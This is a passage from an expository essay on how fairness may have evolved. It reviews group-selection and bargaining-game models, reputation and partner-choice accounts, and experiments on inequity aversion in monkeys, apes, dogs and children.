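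A skeleton with an arrowhead in it does not always show whether the killer came from another group or the victim's own. A killing by another group may reflect competition between groups, but a murder within the band does not, and a high murder rate would suggest that the band was not especially harmonious. Researchers still disagree about how warlike early foragers were, and Bowles calls the subject controversial.

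There is also indirect evidence from population growth. Foraging populations can grow by more than 2 percent a year, enough to double every 35 years, yet the human population hardly grew for 100,000 years, so something must have killed people in large numbers. War is one possible cause, but the climate was also very unstable, and famine would have kept numbers down even without war. In his 2006 model, Bowles counts environmental disasters as contests between groups too, because a group with more altruists might survive them better.

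For the 2009 paper, he calculated the highest cost at which altruism could persist in three Aboriginal populations of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia. War caused about 21 percent of deaths among the Murngin, and their limit was 6.9 percent in very large groups. Among the more peaceful Anbara, war caused 4.5 percent of deaths and the limit was 1.5 percent. These costs are substantial, because without competition between groups, a cost of 3 percent would reduce altruists from 90 percent of a group to 10 percent in 150 generations.

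These limits depend heavily on λ, however. Bowles set it at 2 in this calculation, which means a group with ten percentage points more altruists than its enemy wins about 60 percent of the time. With the value of 1/2 from the table above, it would win 52.5 percent of the time, and the limits would fall to about 1.7 percent for the Murngin and 0.4 percent for the Anbara. The calculation leaves out levelling, which could raise the limits again. Since nobody can measure λ for early humans, we can conclude from the war data only that competition between groups could have favoured altruism, and Bowles does not claim that it did.

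### Competition between customs

Groups can also differ in their customs, and the argument is stronger for customs than for genes. A deckhand who moves to another island brings his genes, but he may soon adopt the local way of dividing fish. If everyone there demands five, or shuns people who demand six, he does better by conforming. Migration can therefore leave differences in custom intact even when it would blur genetic ones.

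Richerson, Boyd and others call the resulting process cultural group selection. Reputation and punishment keep different customs in place on different islands. Islands with some customs then grow more, conquer more or send out more migrants than the rest, and their customs spread. If every island is uniform, the loss inside groups in Price's equation is zero. Nobody has to behave altruistically in the biological sense, because each islander already benefits from keeping to the local custom. Bowles agrees that the mechanism works better for culture than for genes because groups differ more in culture. He cites, among other evidence, a 1995 empirical study by Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson.

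Conquest alone would still be slow. Suppose one island in seven enters a contest each generation, and an island with the better custom beats an island without it three times in four. The custom then needs about 60 generations, or 1,500 years, to spread from a tenth of the islands to nine tenths. Conquest could explain customs that took millennia to spread, but hardly a change that people see in their lifetimes. Imitation is faster, because the people of a poor island can copy a rich one without anyone being defeated.

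When groups with different customs compete, the fair custom has no automatic advantage. Suppose there are three islands where each boat could bring home ten fish. On the first, crewmates always take five each. On the second, people have settled into the stable but wasteful mixture of demands for four and six. On the third, the owner always gets six and the deckhand four. The first island ends up with 25 percent more fish than the second, but no more than the third, where the custom is unequal but wastes nothing.

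If the owners on the third island spend their sixth fish on spears, they may conquer the first island. Competition between groups therefore favours whatever makes a group productive or strong. It favours equal shares when inequality causes waste, quarrels or desertion by warriors, but it can favour inequality when a rich elite organizes the defence.

Competition between groups supports the selection claim less strongly than its supporters want. The mechanism can act in any population whose groups differ and compete, and it explains why very wasteful customs might disappear, but not why fair customs should beat efficient unfair ones.

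### Generous at home, hostile abroad

Success against other groups may also limit who receives fair treatment. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, built a computer simulation in which war depended on individuals' traits, whereas it had been a fixed background condition in earlier models. Individuals could be altruistic or not, and parochial (hostile to outsiders) or tolerant, which made four types.

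The simulated world had 20 groups of 26 members in each generation. Each altruist gave up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shared equally. The altruist got back only 1/26 of that benefit, for a net loss of about 0.009. When two groups met peacefully, each tolerant person gained 0.001 from every tolerant person on the other side, up to 0.026 in total. Within a group, then, tolerant members had an advantage and altruists had a disadvantage.

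Groups with many parochial members, who disliked outsiders, were more likely to have hostile encounters. These encounters were more likely to turn into war when one side had many more fighters than the other. Only parochial altruists fought, because parochial people who were not altruists would not risk their lives. In a war, 14 percent of the fighters died, and a losing group could also lose many of its other members. The winners' children then filled the empty places.

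Neither trait could survive alone. Altruism without hostility cost the altruist and won no wars, and hostility without altruism gave up the gains from peaceful contact and produced no fighters. Together they could spread. The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two conditions:

| | Warlike | Peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Most common type | Parochial altruists | Tolerant non-altruists |
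| Parochial altruists in the population | About 67% | About 4% |
| Encounters between groups that were hostile | About 75% | About 24% |

Shifts between the two conditions were rare but quick, and could take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. In the warlike condition, about 3.6 percent of the population died in war in each generation, far below the 14 percent of deaths attributed to war in Bowles's later survey. When most groups were full of fighters, they were evenly matched and tended to avoid war.

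In the simulation, people who were generous to their own group and friendly to outsiders never became common, partly because the rules did not allow for people who welcome strangers but fight if attacked. Such people could help win defensive wars without giving up the benefits of peace. Leaving them out makes generosity and hostility look more closely linked than they may be.

Choi and Bowles also point out that nobody has found the genes their model assumes, but they cite behaviour that fits it. In an experiment in Papua New Guinea, people could pay to punish someone who had been ungenerous to a third person. When the victim belonged to their own language group, they punished offenders from another group more heavily than offenders from their own.

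The model concerns altruism more than fairness, since it assumes that members share the benefit equally. But if fair dealing spread because it helped groups defeat their rivals, selection would have favoured fairness towards fellow members without extending it to rivals. For example, members of a tribe could share meat equally among themselves while taking it from a neighbouring tribe.

Who counts as a member of the group can change. Choi and Bowles note that teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism, and trade gives people a reason to treat some outsiders well. A deckhand from the next island may come to count as one of the crew because the islanders have changed their view of who belongs or because they need his help, but not because winning wars made their ancestors fair to everyone.

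## How bargaining settles on equal or unequal shares

Competition between groups can eliminate wasteful customs, but an island where crewmates take five fish each has no advantage over one where the owner takes six and the deckhand four. The custom an island ends up with depends on how its people learn what to demand from one another. Game theorists have mostly studied this with the Nash demand game, in which both players get nothing if their demands add up to more than there is to share.

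### Thirds and halves

Skyrms reduced the problem to three possible claims on a cake: a third, a half and two thirds. Modest players, who claim a third, always get it. Greedy players get two thirds, but only from modest partners. Fair players, who claim half, get it unless their partner is greedy. If *x* is the share of modest players in the population and *z* the share of greedy ones, the average payoffs are

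modest: 1/3  fair: (1 − z)/2  greedy: 2x/3

Claiming half is stable once everyone does it, just as demanding five fish out of ten is.

In a population that is half modest and half greedy, the modest players get a third each. The greedy ones get two thirds half the time, so they also average a third. A newcomer who claims half succeeds only against the modest players and averages a quarter, so he dies out. If greedy players become slightly more common, they meet each other more often, fall behind the modest players and decline again. This mixture is therefore stable too, although it wastes a third of the cake on average.

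A population's starting point determines which outcome it reaches. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting populations that lead to it. Under the replicator equation, roughly seven in ten possible starting mixtures lead to everyone claiming an equal share, and the rest lead to a population that is half modest and half greedy. A population that is one-half modest, one-sixth fair and one-third greedy is exactly on the boundary between the two basins, since all three types then receive an average share of one third.

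Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, allowed more claims. Their players divided ten dimes and could demand any whole number of them. They ran 100,000 simulations from random starting points:

| Where the population ended | Runs | Average dimes per player |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 | 5 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27,469 | 4 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8,801 | 3 |
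| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1,483 | 2 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 38 | 1 |

Equal division was more common than all the other outcomes combined, and the most lopsided mixtures almost never appeared. When the players divided the money into larger or smaller units, equal division still emerged between 57 and 63 percent of the time. This somewhat supports the claim that selection tends to produce fair division, but more than a third of these populations ended up wasting money. The percentages are also calculated as if every starting mixture were equally likely, and nobody knows what mixture of habits any real population started with.

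Random experiments can move a population from one outcome to another. The economist Peyton Young proved that if people try random demands, but rarely enough, the population spends nearly all its time at equal division in the very long run. But the wait may be enormous. In a population of 10,000 that has settled on demands of four and six, about 3,333 people demand six. Demanding five beats demanding four only when fewer than a fifth of the population demand six, so 1,334 of the people demanding six would have to try five in the same generation. Alexander and Skyrms doubted that an explanation requiring such a long wait explains much.

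### When like meets like

These results assume that people meet at random. Skyrms also considered populations in which players meet their own type more often than chance would produce. If *p* is a type's share of the population, its members meet each other with probability p + e(1 − p), where *e* is 0 for random meetings and 1 for complete sorting. Sorting helps fair players, because two of them divide the whole cake, and hurts greedy players, because two of them get nothing.

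At *e* = 0.2, a population without fair players settles at 62.5 percent modest and 37.5 percent greedy. A fair newcomer then meets another fair player 20 percent of the time and a modest one 50 percent of the time, for an average payoff of 0.35. The other players average about 0.333, so fair players spread. Fair newcomers can invade the mixture of modest and greedy players once *e* exceeds one sixth.

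But D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, asked why like should meet like. Relatives may live near each other and share a strategy, and children may learn the same habits as their playmates. Skyrms wanted his account to cover people who choose their own strategies too, and a greedy person with any sense avoids other greedy people. Modest players don't care whom they meet, since they get their third from anyone. A newcomer's prospects therefore depend on who does the sorting:

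| Who sorts, by 0.2 | Modest and greedy players before he arrives | Average of a fair newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% and 50% | 0.25 |
| Everyone seeks their own kind | 62.5% and 37.5% | 0.35 |
| Only fair players seek their own kind | 50% and 50% | 0.30 |
| Fair players seek their own kind, greedy players avoid theirs | 37.5% and 62.5% | 0.25 |

The modest and greedy players average 0.33 in every row, so the newcomer spreads only in the second row. D'Arms and his colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The mixture of greedy and modest players came back when only fair players sorted themselves, and its basin grew by about 67 percent when greedy players also avoided each other. It grew by about another 13 percent when being choosy lowered a player's payoff, because modest players don't need to be choosy.

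They also looked for equal division among other animals that hunt together. They said that lions do not divide prey equally, but admitted that their evidence came from a lifetime of watching nature documentaries.

### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms produced sorting without assuming it. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each played the ten-dime game with their eight neighbours and then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 percent of runs, after about 16 generations on average. The few failures all began with fewer than 17 players demanding five dimes.

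Fair play spreads on the grid because players at the edge of a fair cluster earn more than the outsiders next to them. Inside a cluster of players who demand five, each player collects 5 dimes from each of eight neighbours, or 40 in total. At the edge, the most dangerous outsider is a player who demands six and has only players who demand four on his own side. He gets 6 from each of five fours and nothing from the three fives he faces, for a total of 30. The fives next to him collect at least 35, so he copies them and the cluster grows.

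More extreme demands can briefly do better. Someone demanding nine with five neighbours who demand one collects 45, more than anyone around him, so his neighbours copy him. Players who demand nine then meet one another, get nothing, and lose the ground they gained. When Alexander and Skyrms replaced the fixed neighbours with eight new strangers each generation but kept the copying rule, equal division fell back to about 70 percent. So the near-certain result was due to the fixed neighbourhood, not the copying rule.

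This partly answers the objection, because clusters form on their own when people copy their neighbors. But nobody on the grid can move. If a player who demands six could leave neighbors who demand five and settle among those who demand four, greedy players could again avoid both each other and fair players. The grid therefore fits villagers who rarely travel better than it fits people who choose whom to deal with.

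A different difficulty is that Skyrms's players inherit their strategies whole, as if each had a single parent. Tennant (1999), in *Sex and the Evolution of Fair-Dealing*, reports that the results change greatly once two parents contribute genes for a player's strategy. This objection does not apply if players copy strategies from one another instead of inheriting them.

### Learners who dislike inequality

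In all these models, each player's demand is fixed. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* instead gives players preferences, and they work out what to demand as they play. Selfish players compete with inequity-averse ones. Pairs play the Nash demand game repeatedly, and each player learns from the partner's past demands. Evolutionary success then depends only on the goods each player obtains.

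Suppose two players are dividing ten fish and can each demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. A selfish player who expects his partner to demand either 5 or 7.5 will ask for only 2.5 if he thinks the chance of 7.5 is above 50 percent. An inequity-averse player enjoys a small share less when his partner has a large one. If each fish of difference reduces his satisfaction as much as losing a quarter of a fish, he will demand 5 unless he thinks that chance is above 71 percent. This makes him a tougher bargainer and gives two players like him an extra reason to settle on five each.

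In Torsell's model, inequity aversion takes over any population that contains both types, provided that types with higher material payoffs grow faster. Kim and Lee had earlier found that it evolved when players knew each other's type, but that uncertainty about types could undo this. Their players, unlike Torsell's, did not learn as they played, so learning seems to matter a great deal. Torsell's result offers one way to get from the selection claim to the disposition claim, at least where people bargain with the same partner many times.

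### Reputation in the ultimatum game

The ultimatum game poses a harder problem, because refusing a low offer costs the responder money. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, began with a version that has only two possible offers. Suppose that the whole is ten fish, a high offer is four and a low offer is one. Stingy players offer one and accept anything. Fair players offer four and refuse less. Soft players offer four but accept anything. If each pair plays once in each role, the totals for the row player are:

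| | Other is stingy | Other is soft | Other is fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stingy | 10 | 13 | 4 |
| Soft | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Fair | 6 | 10 | 10 |

A fair population can become entirely stingy, even though a stingy newcomer earns only 4 while everyone else earns 10. Soft players do exactly as well as fair ones in a fair population, so their numbers can drift upwards by chance, and they do better than fair ones whenever a stingy player turns up. Once there are enough soft players, stingy players prosper at their expense and take over the whole population.

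Reputation closes this gap. Suppose generous proposers sometimes hear that a responder accepts low offers, and then offer him three fish on average instead of four. A soft player among fair players then earns 9 while the fair players earn 10 or more, so soft players can no longer spread. If there are only fair and stingy players, the fair ones take over when they start as more than 30 percent of the population. Refusing a low offer still means losing a fish today, but it leads to better offers later from people who have heard about the refusal.

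Nowak and his colleagues also simulated 100 players who could make any offer and set any minimum. When nobody learned about past deals, offers and minimums both fell close to zero. As more players heard about each accepted offer, both rose towards half.

Offers in the model stop at half partly because of a rule that no player could demand more as a responder than he kept as a proposer. Nowak and colleagues explain in a note that without this rule, if proposers knew exactly what each responder would accept, the responders would end up with almost everything. A responder's known refusal to accept less works like a first offer. So reputation explains why responders can escape tiny offers, but it shifts power from proposers to responders, and equal shares need some further cause.

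### Chance, error and repeated offers

Strangers who play once and leave no record cannot build reputations. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* finds that, in a simple model with selection alone, responders who cannot commit in advance evolve to accept any positive offer. In experiments, even anonymous players often refuse such offers, so theorists have looked for other factors that might favour refusal.

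Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, proposed that chance and error are enough to keep average offers and minimum demands well above zero. In their model, players make mistakes about which strategies do well, and new strategies keep appearing at random. To see why offers might rise, suppose responders' minimums are equally likely to fall anywhere between nothing and the whole sum. An offer of a share *p* is accepted with probability *p*, so the proposer averages p(1 − p), which is highest at one half. Proposers then do well to be generous, and because they rarely make low offers, responders rarely lose anything by being willing to refuse them.

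The model's weak point is its source of high minimums. A minimum picked at random between 0 and 100 percent is 50 percent on average, so mutation alone pushes demands towards the middle. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, reviewed the model and concluded that bias in the mutations drives its results. Even a corrected version predicts that the most common minimum is zero and that higher ones become steadily rarer, but experimenters find a different pattern. Chance may help sustain fairness, but the model is not good evidence that chance produced it.

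Repeated meetings between the same two players can also overcome unfairness. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty, 2026) studies two separate populations, one that always makes offers and one that always receives them. An offer is either half or a small amount, and both sides choose at the same time. A player may be always fair, always unfair, or may comply, which means starting high and then matching the other side's previous move.

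Complying offerers solve the problem of the soft responder because they leave soft responders with less than those who insist on half. Suppose the low amount is one fish out of ten. A responder who settles for one gets five in the first round and one in each later round. With two rounds on average, that responder gets three fish per round, while a responder who insists on five gets five.

Unfairness can pay against a complying responder, who lowers his demand after the first round to match the offer. The unfair offerer gets nothing in the first round, when he could have had five, but keeps nine in every later round, four more than under equal division. He comes out ahead if the game lasts more than 2.25 rounds on average. Mandal and colleagues find a similar critical length. In shorter games, fairness can hold when both sides comply. In longer games, an unfair offerer has time to recover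 his initial loss, so fairness requires offerers who comply and responders who always insist on half. The model allows only equal division or a very low offer, so it can't show whether shares of six and four would last.

### Freedom to choose partners

If a deckhand dislikes his share of the catch and can join another boat, he may not need to refuse the fish he is offered. In 2013 the evolutionary theorists Nicolas Baumard and Jean-Baptiste André and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber argued that human fairness evolved because people competed to be chosen as partners. A person would be left without partners if he took too much and exploited if he took too little.

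This route can explain proportional fairness, which the other models leave out because their players contribute nothing to the cake. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) reports a set of simulations in which 500 individuals looked for partners with whom to produce something. Half the possible types were twice as productive as the other half, and each individual's type was assigned at random at birth. In each pair, one partner chosen at random proposed a division, and the other could accept it or go back to searching. At the start, everyone made stingy offers and was willing to accept any offer.

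When finding a new partner was quick, the more productive partner in an unequal pair ended up with 66 percent of what they produced and the less productive one with 33 percent. Equally productive partners split what they produced evenly. The division depended on what each could get with someone else. For example, two strong fishermen who catch four fish take two each. A strong one and a weak one together catch three, and the strong one won't accept less than the two he could get with another strong partner. That leaves one for the weak fisherman, the same as he would get by splitting a catch of two with another weak partner.

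The result also held when productivity varied continuously and small neural networks set the offers and minimums. But when new partners were hard to find, whoever set the division kept most of the catch, even if he had produced less than half of it.

So the mechanism depends on people having other partners to turn to, and on chance deciding who sets the terms. A fisherman who walks away from a bad division may set the next one himself, and the smallest share he will accept reflects that. But a deckhand who owns no boat can't expect to set the terms on the next boat either, and if there are ten deckhands for every boat, leaving may mean going hungry. Partner choice then rewards people according to how hard they are to replace, which may differ greatly from how much work they did. A crewmate who can no longer fish gets nothing from it.

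### Fairness as a way to pick an equilibrium

The economist Ken Binmore starts from the folk theorem, under which people who deal with each other repeatedly have a huge number of possible arrangements. People who cannot settle on one waste time and food in quarrels. In *How and Why Did Fairness Norms Evolve?*, Binmore (2001) argues that fairness evolved as a device for choosing among these arrangements, much as guests at a dinner party share out a scarce dish without discussing it.

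The device he has in mind resembles the original position of the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the terms of their society as Harsanyi's players chose a division, before learning their places. Both men assumed that people then keep to the agreement. Binmore drops that assumption, because early foragers had no court or police to enforce such agreements, and asks which rule would leave nobody with a reason to cheat. He arrives at one that psychologists had already found in experiments. If *g* is what each of two people gains from cooperating, and *w* is how worthy others consider them, then

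g₁/w₁ = g₂/w₂

Two people who gain equally from cooperating end up with unequal shares if one of them could get more alone. Suppose an owner could catch four fish alone, a deckhand could catch none, and together they catch ten. Cooperation gains them six fish. If they count as equally worthy, each gains three, so the owner goes home with seven and the deckhand with three.

Worthiness comes from custom. Binmore suspects that biology fixed the rule, which began with sharing food among relatives, and that culture sets how much weight a stranger gets. He expects social evolution to adjust these weights until the fair outcome matches the Nash bargaining solution, the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. That division favours whoever is less desperate. Suppose neither man can catch anything alone, the owner values every fish equally, and the deckhand's benefit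 rises with the square root of what he eats because he is hungry. If they divide ten fish, the product x√(10 − x) is largest when the owner's share *x* is six and two thirds. The deckhand gets three and a third, and Binmore thinks both men would in time come to see this as fair.

His theory explains why people within a society can agree so readily about what is fair, while societies differ. It is hard to test, because a researcher can fit almost any division by adjusting the worthiness weights afterward. But its link to bargaining strength makes it testable in principle, since researchers could measure what each side would have without a deal. If he is right, fairness norms settle disputes on terms that reflect power. He rejects the idea that anyone has a natural duty to be just, and his account does not support the claim that fairness binds every reasoner.

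### Visible labels

In the Nash demand game, unequal demands waste food because people who demand six keep meeting each other. Players can avoid this waste if they can tell in advance who should demand what. Suppose the islanders come from a north shore and a south shore, and can tell from an accent which shore someone is from. Northerners demand six fish from southerners, southerners demand four from northerners, and people from the same shore take five each.

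Nobody gains by departing from this custom. A southerner who asks a northerner for five gets nothing, and a northerner who asks a southerner for five gets one fish less than usual. Mixed crews also waste nothing, since the two sides share all ten fish, whereas everyone averages four in an unlabelled population of fours and sixes. Labels therefore remove the waste that had worked against inequality, and the same copying of successful neighbours can now make inequality persist.

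The labels can be meaningless at first. In 2001 Young, Robert Axtell and Joshua Epstein published a simulation in which each agent remembered how recent partners had behaved and usually chose the demand that would have done best against them. When agents had visible labels, such as colours, they could keep separate memories for each label. If several agents of one colour made high demands by accident, the others learned to demand less from agents of that colour, whose high demands then began to succeed. Classes could form this way and last a long time, even though all the agents had started with the same abilities and rule.

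The philosopher Cailin O'Connor built on such models in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). She argued that categories such as gender can support lasting inequity even among people who have no prejudice and differ only in their label. Models of proportional fairness, in which partners first work and then divide what they have made, also readily produce unfair conventions, whether or not people adjust their demands to how much their partner worked.

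### When the slower side gains

If labels create two groups, how fast each group learns can determine which one does better. In 2003 the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed that the slower side can gain, which they called the Red King effect. The name reverses the Red Queen hypothesis, in which species must keep evolving just to keep up with each other.

In the two-shores example, suppose southerners adapt so fast that northerners have hardly changed by the time they finish. The southerners settle on whatever demand does best against the northerners' original habits. If more than a fifth of northerners demand six, asking for five is too risky, and southerners usually do best with a safe four. Northerners then slowly learn to demand six, since every southerner asks for only four, and the southerners end up with the smaller share because they adapted first.

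The size of the advantage depends on how unequal the possible terms are. If every starting mixture of northern demands is equally likely, the outcomes are:

| Possible demands | Slow side gets more | Equal shares | Fast side gets more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 or 6 | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| 3, 5 or 7 | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| 1, 5 or 9 | 3% | 53% | 43% |

Fast learners often give way and ask for four because they lose little by doing so. When giving way means asking for one, the loss is so large that they would rather risk asking for five or nine, and the advantage moves to them. The Red King effect, in which slow learners have the advantage, is therefore strongest when the inequality is mild.

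The philosopher Justin Bruner applied this to minorities. If southerners make up a tenth of the population and people meet at random, nine in ten of a southerner's partners are northerners, but only one in ten of a northerner's partners is a southerner. Southerners therefore learn to deal with northerners much faster than northerners learn to deal with southerners. Southerners can end up with the smaller share simply because there are fewer of them. The effect depends on people learning from their own group's dealings with the other group, and it could favour the minority where the possible terms are extreme.

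### Unequal fallbacks

Differences in power favor one side more directly. Suppose an owner can catch three fish alone, so he gets three if bargaining fails, while a deckhand gets nothing. For simplicity, let both sides demand only four or six. If a fraction *b* of deckhands demand six, an owner who demands six averages 6(1 − b) + 3b. This is more than the four he is sure to get by demanding four, as long as fewer than two thirds of deckhands demand six. If a fraction *a* of owners demand six, a deckhand who demands six averages 6(1 − a), which is more than four only if fewer than one third of owners demand six.

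Owners can therefore hold out in many populations where deckhands cannot. Four ninths of the possible starting points always lead to a custom in which the owner gets six and the deckhand gets four. One ninth always lead to the reverse, and for the remaining four ninths the outcome depends on how far and how fast each side moves.

The advantage can also reinforce itself. An owner who regularly takes six fish can trade one for better nets and catch more when he works alone. Once he can catch four by himself, demanding six never leaves him worse off than demanding four, while a deckhand who also demands six gets nothing.

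## Whether a sense of fairness is part of human nature

The islanders in these models settle on five fish each, or on six and four, without needing any feelings about fairness. The disposition claim is that humans evolved to have such feelings. If so, children should come to care about shares wherever they grow up, and so should adults in very different societies. Other cooperative animals may care too, though the disposition could also have evolved after our ancestors split from the other apes.

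### Monkeys, cucumbers and grapes

In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal described an experiment in which brown capuchin monkeys handed back small pieces of granite in exchange for food. Two monkeys sat side by side and took turns. All of them would exchange a stone for cucumber, but when they could choose they took a grape at least 90 percent of the time. The monkey under test always got cucumber, and the experimenters varied what happened next to her:

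- her partner also exchanged a stone for cucumber;
- her partner exchanged a stone for a grape;
- her partner got a grape for nothing;
- she had no partner, and the experimenter put a grape in the empty place.

Five females completed the tests, with 50 exchanges in each condition. In the previous two years of bartering, they had failed to return the stone less than 5 percent of the time. When a partner earned a grape, they refused 43 percent of exchanges by keeping or throwing the stone or rejecting the cucumber. They refused even more often when the partner got the grape without trading for it. Males had not reacted to unequal rewards in preliminary tests.

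*Attending to the Outcome of Others* (Fletcher, 2008) recounts a problem that the psychologist Clive Wynne found in these numbers. The monkeys refused 49 percent of exchanges when the grape was in the empty place, although nobody was getting a better deal. Brosnan and de Waal had pointed out that refusals fell during those sessions but rose when a partner was eating the grapes. With only five monkeys, though, this is weak evidence, because even if all five had changed in the same direction, chance alone would produce such agreement one time in 16.

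The anthropologist Joseph Henrich objected that a monkey who refuses the cucumber makes the inequality worse, because her partner keeps the grape. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion, α measures how much the monkey dislikes having less than her partner. If a grape is worth three pieces of cucumber, accepting the cucumber leaves a gap of two and is worth 1 − 2α to her, while refusing it leaves a gap of three and is worth −3α. Accepting is better no matter how large α is, so an animal that simply disliked inequality would eat the cucumber.

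Brosnan and de Waal later replied that people do the same thing. In a variant of the ultimatum game where the proposer keeps his share whatever the responder does, people still refuse low offers, though about half as often as in the ordinary game. Outside the laboratory, a protest may also bring a larger share next time or start the search for a better partner. By 2014 they argued more broadly that protest against a smaller share is widespread among animals that cooperate with non-relatives. An animal that can foresee its partner's annoyance may also give up a larger share to keep the partnership going, but Brosnan and de Waal had evidence of this only in chimpanzees and humans.

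Fletcher tried a design that avoided both objections. A male capuchin could pull either of two drawers, each of which gave him one piece of food. One drawer also gave his partner one piece, and the other gave the partner three. Six of the seven monkeys chose the equal drawer more often when a partner was there than when they were alone, though the difference was statistically reliable for only one of them. They gave up no food by choosing it, so the result doesn't show that they would give anything up for equality. A monkey who only wanted to keep food from a rival would also have pulled the equal drawer.

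### Inequality or disappointment

A monkey who sees an experimenter pick up a grape may be annoyed to get cucumber, whoever gets the grape. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) describes how Jan Engelmann and colleagues tested this possibility with nine chimpanzees in 2017. The chimpanzees always received the worse food, from either a person or a machine, while the better food went either to a partner or to an empty room. They refused more often when a person delivered the food, with or without a partner. If inequality had bothered them, they should have refused more often when they had a partner. They seemed disappointed in the human, who could have treated them better. Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on 12 macaques in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal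 behaviour*, and found that the presence of a partner also had an effect.

Most of these experiments are too small to settle much on their own, and the results for capuchins have been inconsistent, as Schweinfurth and Call (2021) note in *Inequity aversion in capuchins*. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, therefore collected the original data from 23 studies in which animals could accept or refuse a reward. The data cover 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. The table converts their main estimates into odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means that a condition did not change the odds of refusing.

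| What was compared | Odds ratio for refusing | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Partner does better, against all other conditions | 1.29 | 0.97 to 1.72 |
| Better food on show, against none on show | 1.67 | 1.11 to 2.60 |
| Better food on show and a partner does better, against better food on show only | 1.00 | 0.68 to 1.41 |

Animals refused more often when they could see better food. If they normally refused 20 percent of the time, an odds ratio of 1.67 would raise this to 29 percent. When better food was visible, whether a partner received it made no detectable difference. Ritov and colleagues also found no significant effect of inequality in chimpanzees alone, in capuchins alone, or in the group of species for which earlier researchers had reported one. These species are all cooperative, so the result counts against the theory that cooperation with non-relatives produces a dislike of inequality.

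The title of Ritov and colleagues' paper is accurate, but a lack of evidence for an effect does not show that there is none. The interval in the last row is compatible with a rise in refusals from 20 to 26 percent. Ritov and colleagues could not get data from seven eligible studies, though only one of those had reported inequity aversion. They also had to leave out experiments like Fletcher's, in which animals choose between two divisions, and every experiment on dogs, because the dog experiments usually count how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up.

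Dogs often react to unequal rewards. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (McGetrick and Range, 2018) reports that researchers have tested more than 140 dogs. Dogs don't mind getting worse food than their partner, but they stop cooperating if they get nothing while the partner gets something. *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs' responses in inequity paradigms* suggests that they may be responding to whether they think they can get the reward, rather than comparing their reward with their partner's.

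Some recent evidence comes from bonobos, which are as closely related to us as chimpanzees are. Radovanović and colleagues repeated an older experiment at Leipzig Zoo and combined the two sets of results, which covered nine bonobos and 2,027 trials. The odds that a bonobo would exchange a token were 3.25 times higher when its partner got the same food than when its partner got better food. They then repeated Engelmann's experiment with six bonobos. The animals refused food most often when a machine delivered it and a partner got better food, so disappointment with a human cannot explain that result.

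But the bonobos did not refuse more often when a person created the same inequality, although they had in the first experiment. Radovanović and colleagues had no good explanation for this. The key result also rests on only three animals, because each bonobo dealt with either the person or the machine. The result justifies testing more bonobos, but it is not yet a good reason to think that our common ancestor cared about fairness.

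### Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game

Two groups of researchers have had chimpanzees play versions of the ultimatum game, with different results. In 2007 Keith Jensen and colleagues found that proposers tended to offer as little as they could and that responders accepted what they were offered. The chimpanzees behaved like the purely selfish players of economic theory, whereas human players usually don't.

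In 2013 Darby Proctor and colleagues, including Brosnan and de Waal, tried a simpler procedure. The proposer chose between two coloured tokens, one for an equal division and one for a division in its own favour. In one condition, the partner had to pass the token to the experimenter before either of them got any food. Both chimpanzees and children aged three to five chose the equal token more often when they needed the partner's help.

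This looks like the human pattern, but the responders never refused an offer, although some spat water at a selfish partner. Because selfish offers always succeeded, the threat of losing everything doesn't easily explain why proposers chose equal splits. They may have been trying to avoid a quarrel, as Brosnan and de Waal's theory would predict. The experiment doesn't show that chimpanzee responders will give up a reward to reject an unfair share, which is the human behaviour most in need of an explanation.

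The animal evidence gives little support to the idea that human fairness is an ancient inheritance, but we can infer much less from it about whether fairness evolved later in humans. Ritov and colleagues suggest that our ancestors came to depend unusually heavily on their partners, while other cooperative animals may divide food by dominance. They also suggest that some species may not be able to reason well enough to keep track of how two animals are treated and imagine a fairer alternative.

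### Children who refuse sweets

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. Two children of the same sex and about the same age sat facing each other over a device that held two trays of small treats. One child decided for both, either accepting the division on offer or refusing it so that neither got anything.

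Some divisions were equal, with one treat each. In the others, half of the deciding children were offered one treat and their partner four, and the other half were offered four and their partner one. Blake and colleagues counted children as averse to inequality if they refused unequal divisions more often than equal ones. A refusal could not be generosity, because the other child always lost treats too.

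In all seven places, children came to refuse when they would get less than their partner. They did so by the age of four to six in Boston and in the Canadian town of Antigonish, but only by ten in a Maya village of 500 people in Mexico. The other children came from Dakar in Senegal and from villages in India, Peru and Uganda. Only in the American, Canadian and Ugandan places did children also refuse to get more than their partner, and they began to do so several years later than they began refusing to get less.

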